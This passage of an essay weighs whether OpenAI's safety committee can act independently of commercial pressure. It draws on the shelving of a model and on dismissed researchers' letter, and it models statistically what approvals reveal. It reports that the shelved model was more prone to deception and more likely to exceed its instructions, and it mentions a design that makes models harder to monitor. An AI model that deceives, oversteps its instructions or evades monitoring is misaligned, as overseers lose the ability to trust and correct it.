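Later in September OpenAI went further and abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). Saachi Jain, the new head of safety systems, said the model had done badly in alignment tests. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task.

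Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, called OpenAI's decision "seemingly unilateral". He credited the company for it but argued that a private company should not be the one to decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. In theory, the committee gives the charity a say in that decision. But an employee gave the public explanation, and there is no public evidence that the committee made the decision or that the model reached its final review.

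If management rejected GPT-6.1 on its own, the committee had nothing to veto. Management might have rejected the model on its merits, or because it expected Kolter and his colleagues to refuse it. In the second case, the committee would have had a large effect without doing anything that outsiders could observe.

The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 is also weak evidence that OpenAI would put safety before profit. Customers do not want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, and another incident like the Hugging Face break-in could have been very damaging. Even an owner that cared only about the value of its shares might have made the same decision.

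OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) noted in *AI #195*. This was within two months of the planned launch, and GPT-6 Astra was on sale in the meantime. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. The committee presumably reviewed GPT-6.2 under its approval right, but its approval would be little evidence for or against its independence.

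The timing of the delays counts slightly against the simplest version of the critics' claim, that the share price governed OpenAI's safety decisions. If it had, delays should have been rare in the months before the company raised money. But OpenAI slowed Astra in August and shelved GPT-6.1 in September, then reportedly raised $11 billion in November at a much higher valuation than in March. Either the approaching share sale did not deter management, or management correctly expected investors not to mind, which would make the delays less of a sacrifice.

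### The dismissed employees' letter

In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed the week before, wrote to the committee and to the company's Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. Their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, argued that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts.

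Tomek Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, when it investigated the Hugging Face incident. Mikita Balesni had been working on an agreement between AI companies to keep their models' reasoning readable. Both denied going beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders. Jasmine Wang said she had accidentally opened a sensitive email because the company had failed to remove her access to an executive's inbox, and that she had reported it within minutes. All three denied leaking information about Astra to The Information, a technology news site.

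This is their side of an employment dispute, and it does not establish that OpenAI dismissed them for raising safety concerns. They also did not accuse the committee of approving a dangerous model or mention the Foundation's stock. But the letter shows how the committee could fail even if the endowment had no influence on it. If a researcher keeps quiet about a worrying result, the committee may approve an unsafe model in good faith.

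Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to keep its promise to give outside safety auditors employee-like access, to avoid developments that would make its models harder to monitor, and to reaffirm that researchers could speak openly with each other and with outside experts. OpenAI soon made some progress on the first request. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), it announced agreements with four outside groups, including METR. The groups can publish independently, though OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. These assessors could eventually give the committee evidence that does not come from the company's own staff.

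The letter also suggests that employees' attitudes may have changed since 2023, when they helped to defeat the nonprofit's board. It says that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, and credits Wang with coining the term "pacing". A committee that wanted a long delay in 2026 might have had the support of hundreds of employees, though the dismissals may have made them less willing to express it.

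### Investigations and the mission report

Official investigations have so far revealed little about the committee's decisions. The California lawsuit over the break-in concerns how the company tested its models. Florida's Attorney General sued OpenAI in June 2026 over alleged deceptive practices and harm to the state's residents. According to Tech Brew, in Congress the House Oversight Committee opened an inquiry, while others called for the Securities and Exchange Commission to review Altman's investments.

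In February 2026, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law by releasing a model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this. A regulator investigating such a claim could ask what the committee had seen before the launch and whether any member had objected.

The company's first annual report on its mission could answer some of these questions without an investigation. The 2025 agreements require a report every year, so the first was due around the end of October 2026. OpenAI had not published it when the Not For Private Gain coalition completed its review in September. The coalition asked for an account of how the committee had learned of safety incidents, what it had done in response, and how directors had handled particular conflicts between their duties to the two boards. The agreements do not specifically require any of this, so a report that only described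 OpenAI's products and grants might still comply.

### The record as evidence

The events since 2023 can each be explained in more than one way:

| Event | Who appears to have decided | Cost | Why it doesn't settle the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal of Altman, 2023 | Nonprofit board, which then gave way | Threatened the company's survival | The board gave way with a small stake |
| Two formal delays, by May 2026 | The committee | Unknown | They may have been short or minor |
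| Training pause after the break-in, 2026 | Management | Two weeks, longer for the largest runs | The company needed to fix its security anyway |
| Delay of GPT-6 Astra | Management | Several weeks | The committee's part is unknown |
| Release of GPT-6 Astra | Management, probably with the committee's approval | None from delay | The safeguards may have been good enough |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Management | One model, with a successor by November | The model was also a commercial risk |
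| Release of GPT-6.2 Astra | Not established | None known | Approval fits either view |

The record rules out some extreme claims. If Kolter's sworn testimony was true, the committee is more than a formality. OpenAI's management does not always release models as soon as it can. An owner with little ordinary stock can fail to keep its decision in force. None of this shows whether the present endowment makes the committee more lenient.

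Counting approvals will not do much to reveal bias either. Suppose 1 in 20 of the models the committee reviews is too dangerous to release, and a strict committee stops 80 percent of those while a biased one stops 40 percent. The strict committee would still approve 20 models in a row 44 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the biased one. Such a run would be only about one and a half times as likely from a biased committee.

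Good screening by management makes approvals even less informative. If only 1 in 100 of the models reaching the committee is too dangerous, the stricter committee has an 85 percent chance of approving 20 in a row, and the more lenient one has a 92 percent chance. Outsiders could watch for years without learning which kind of committee it was.

Vetoes would be somewhat stronger evidence. In the first example, the strict committee would be nearly three times as likely to veto exactly two of 20 releases. But this comparison assumes that both vetoes stopped dangerous models. A biased committee might ask for just as many delays over problems that took a few days to fix, and Kolter's testimony does not rule this out.

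### Evidence that could separate the explanations

A long, costly delay over a risk to outsiders would be the strongest evidence against the critics, especially if the committee had blocked a release that management wanted.

An approval would be harder to interpret, because even members with serious doubts might honestly have concluded that the benefits outweighed the risk. But if the committee demanded strong evidence of safety for a minor product and accepted weaker evidence for a flagship model with similar risks, money would be a plausible explanation. OpenAI could make such comparisons possible by publishing, after a suitable interval, what management recommended, what the committee decided, and how long any release was delayed and why.

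Such a pattern would show that commercial pressure influenced the committee, but not that the pressure came from the endowment. Members' votes could help identify the source. The endowment gives all the members the same reason to approve a release, since they serve the same charity, but only some also sit on the company's board. If those members regularly voted to release models that Kolter and Christiano wanted to hold back, their double role would be a better explanation than the Foundation's stock. Expertise might also explain the split, since Kolter and Christiano are the AI specialists and might see dangers that the others miss.

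A decision about monitoring could test whether the committee would accept a large loss to OpenAI. Not For Private Gain cited a report that a new technique had made Astra smarter and cheaper to run but harder to monitor, though Korbak and colleagues called such designs "supposed". If the technique is real, the committee could forbid OpenAI to use it in future models until the company has another reliable way to monitor them. If no such method emerged, OpenAI would give up performance in every new model for as long as the ban lasted, and competitors could use the technique to win its customers. By keeping the ban, the committee would accept a much larger loss than that from any delay OpenAI has disclosed.
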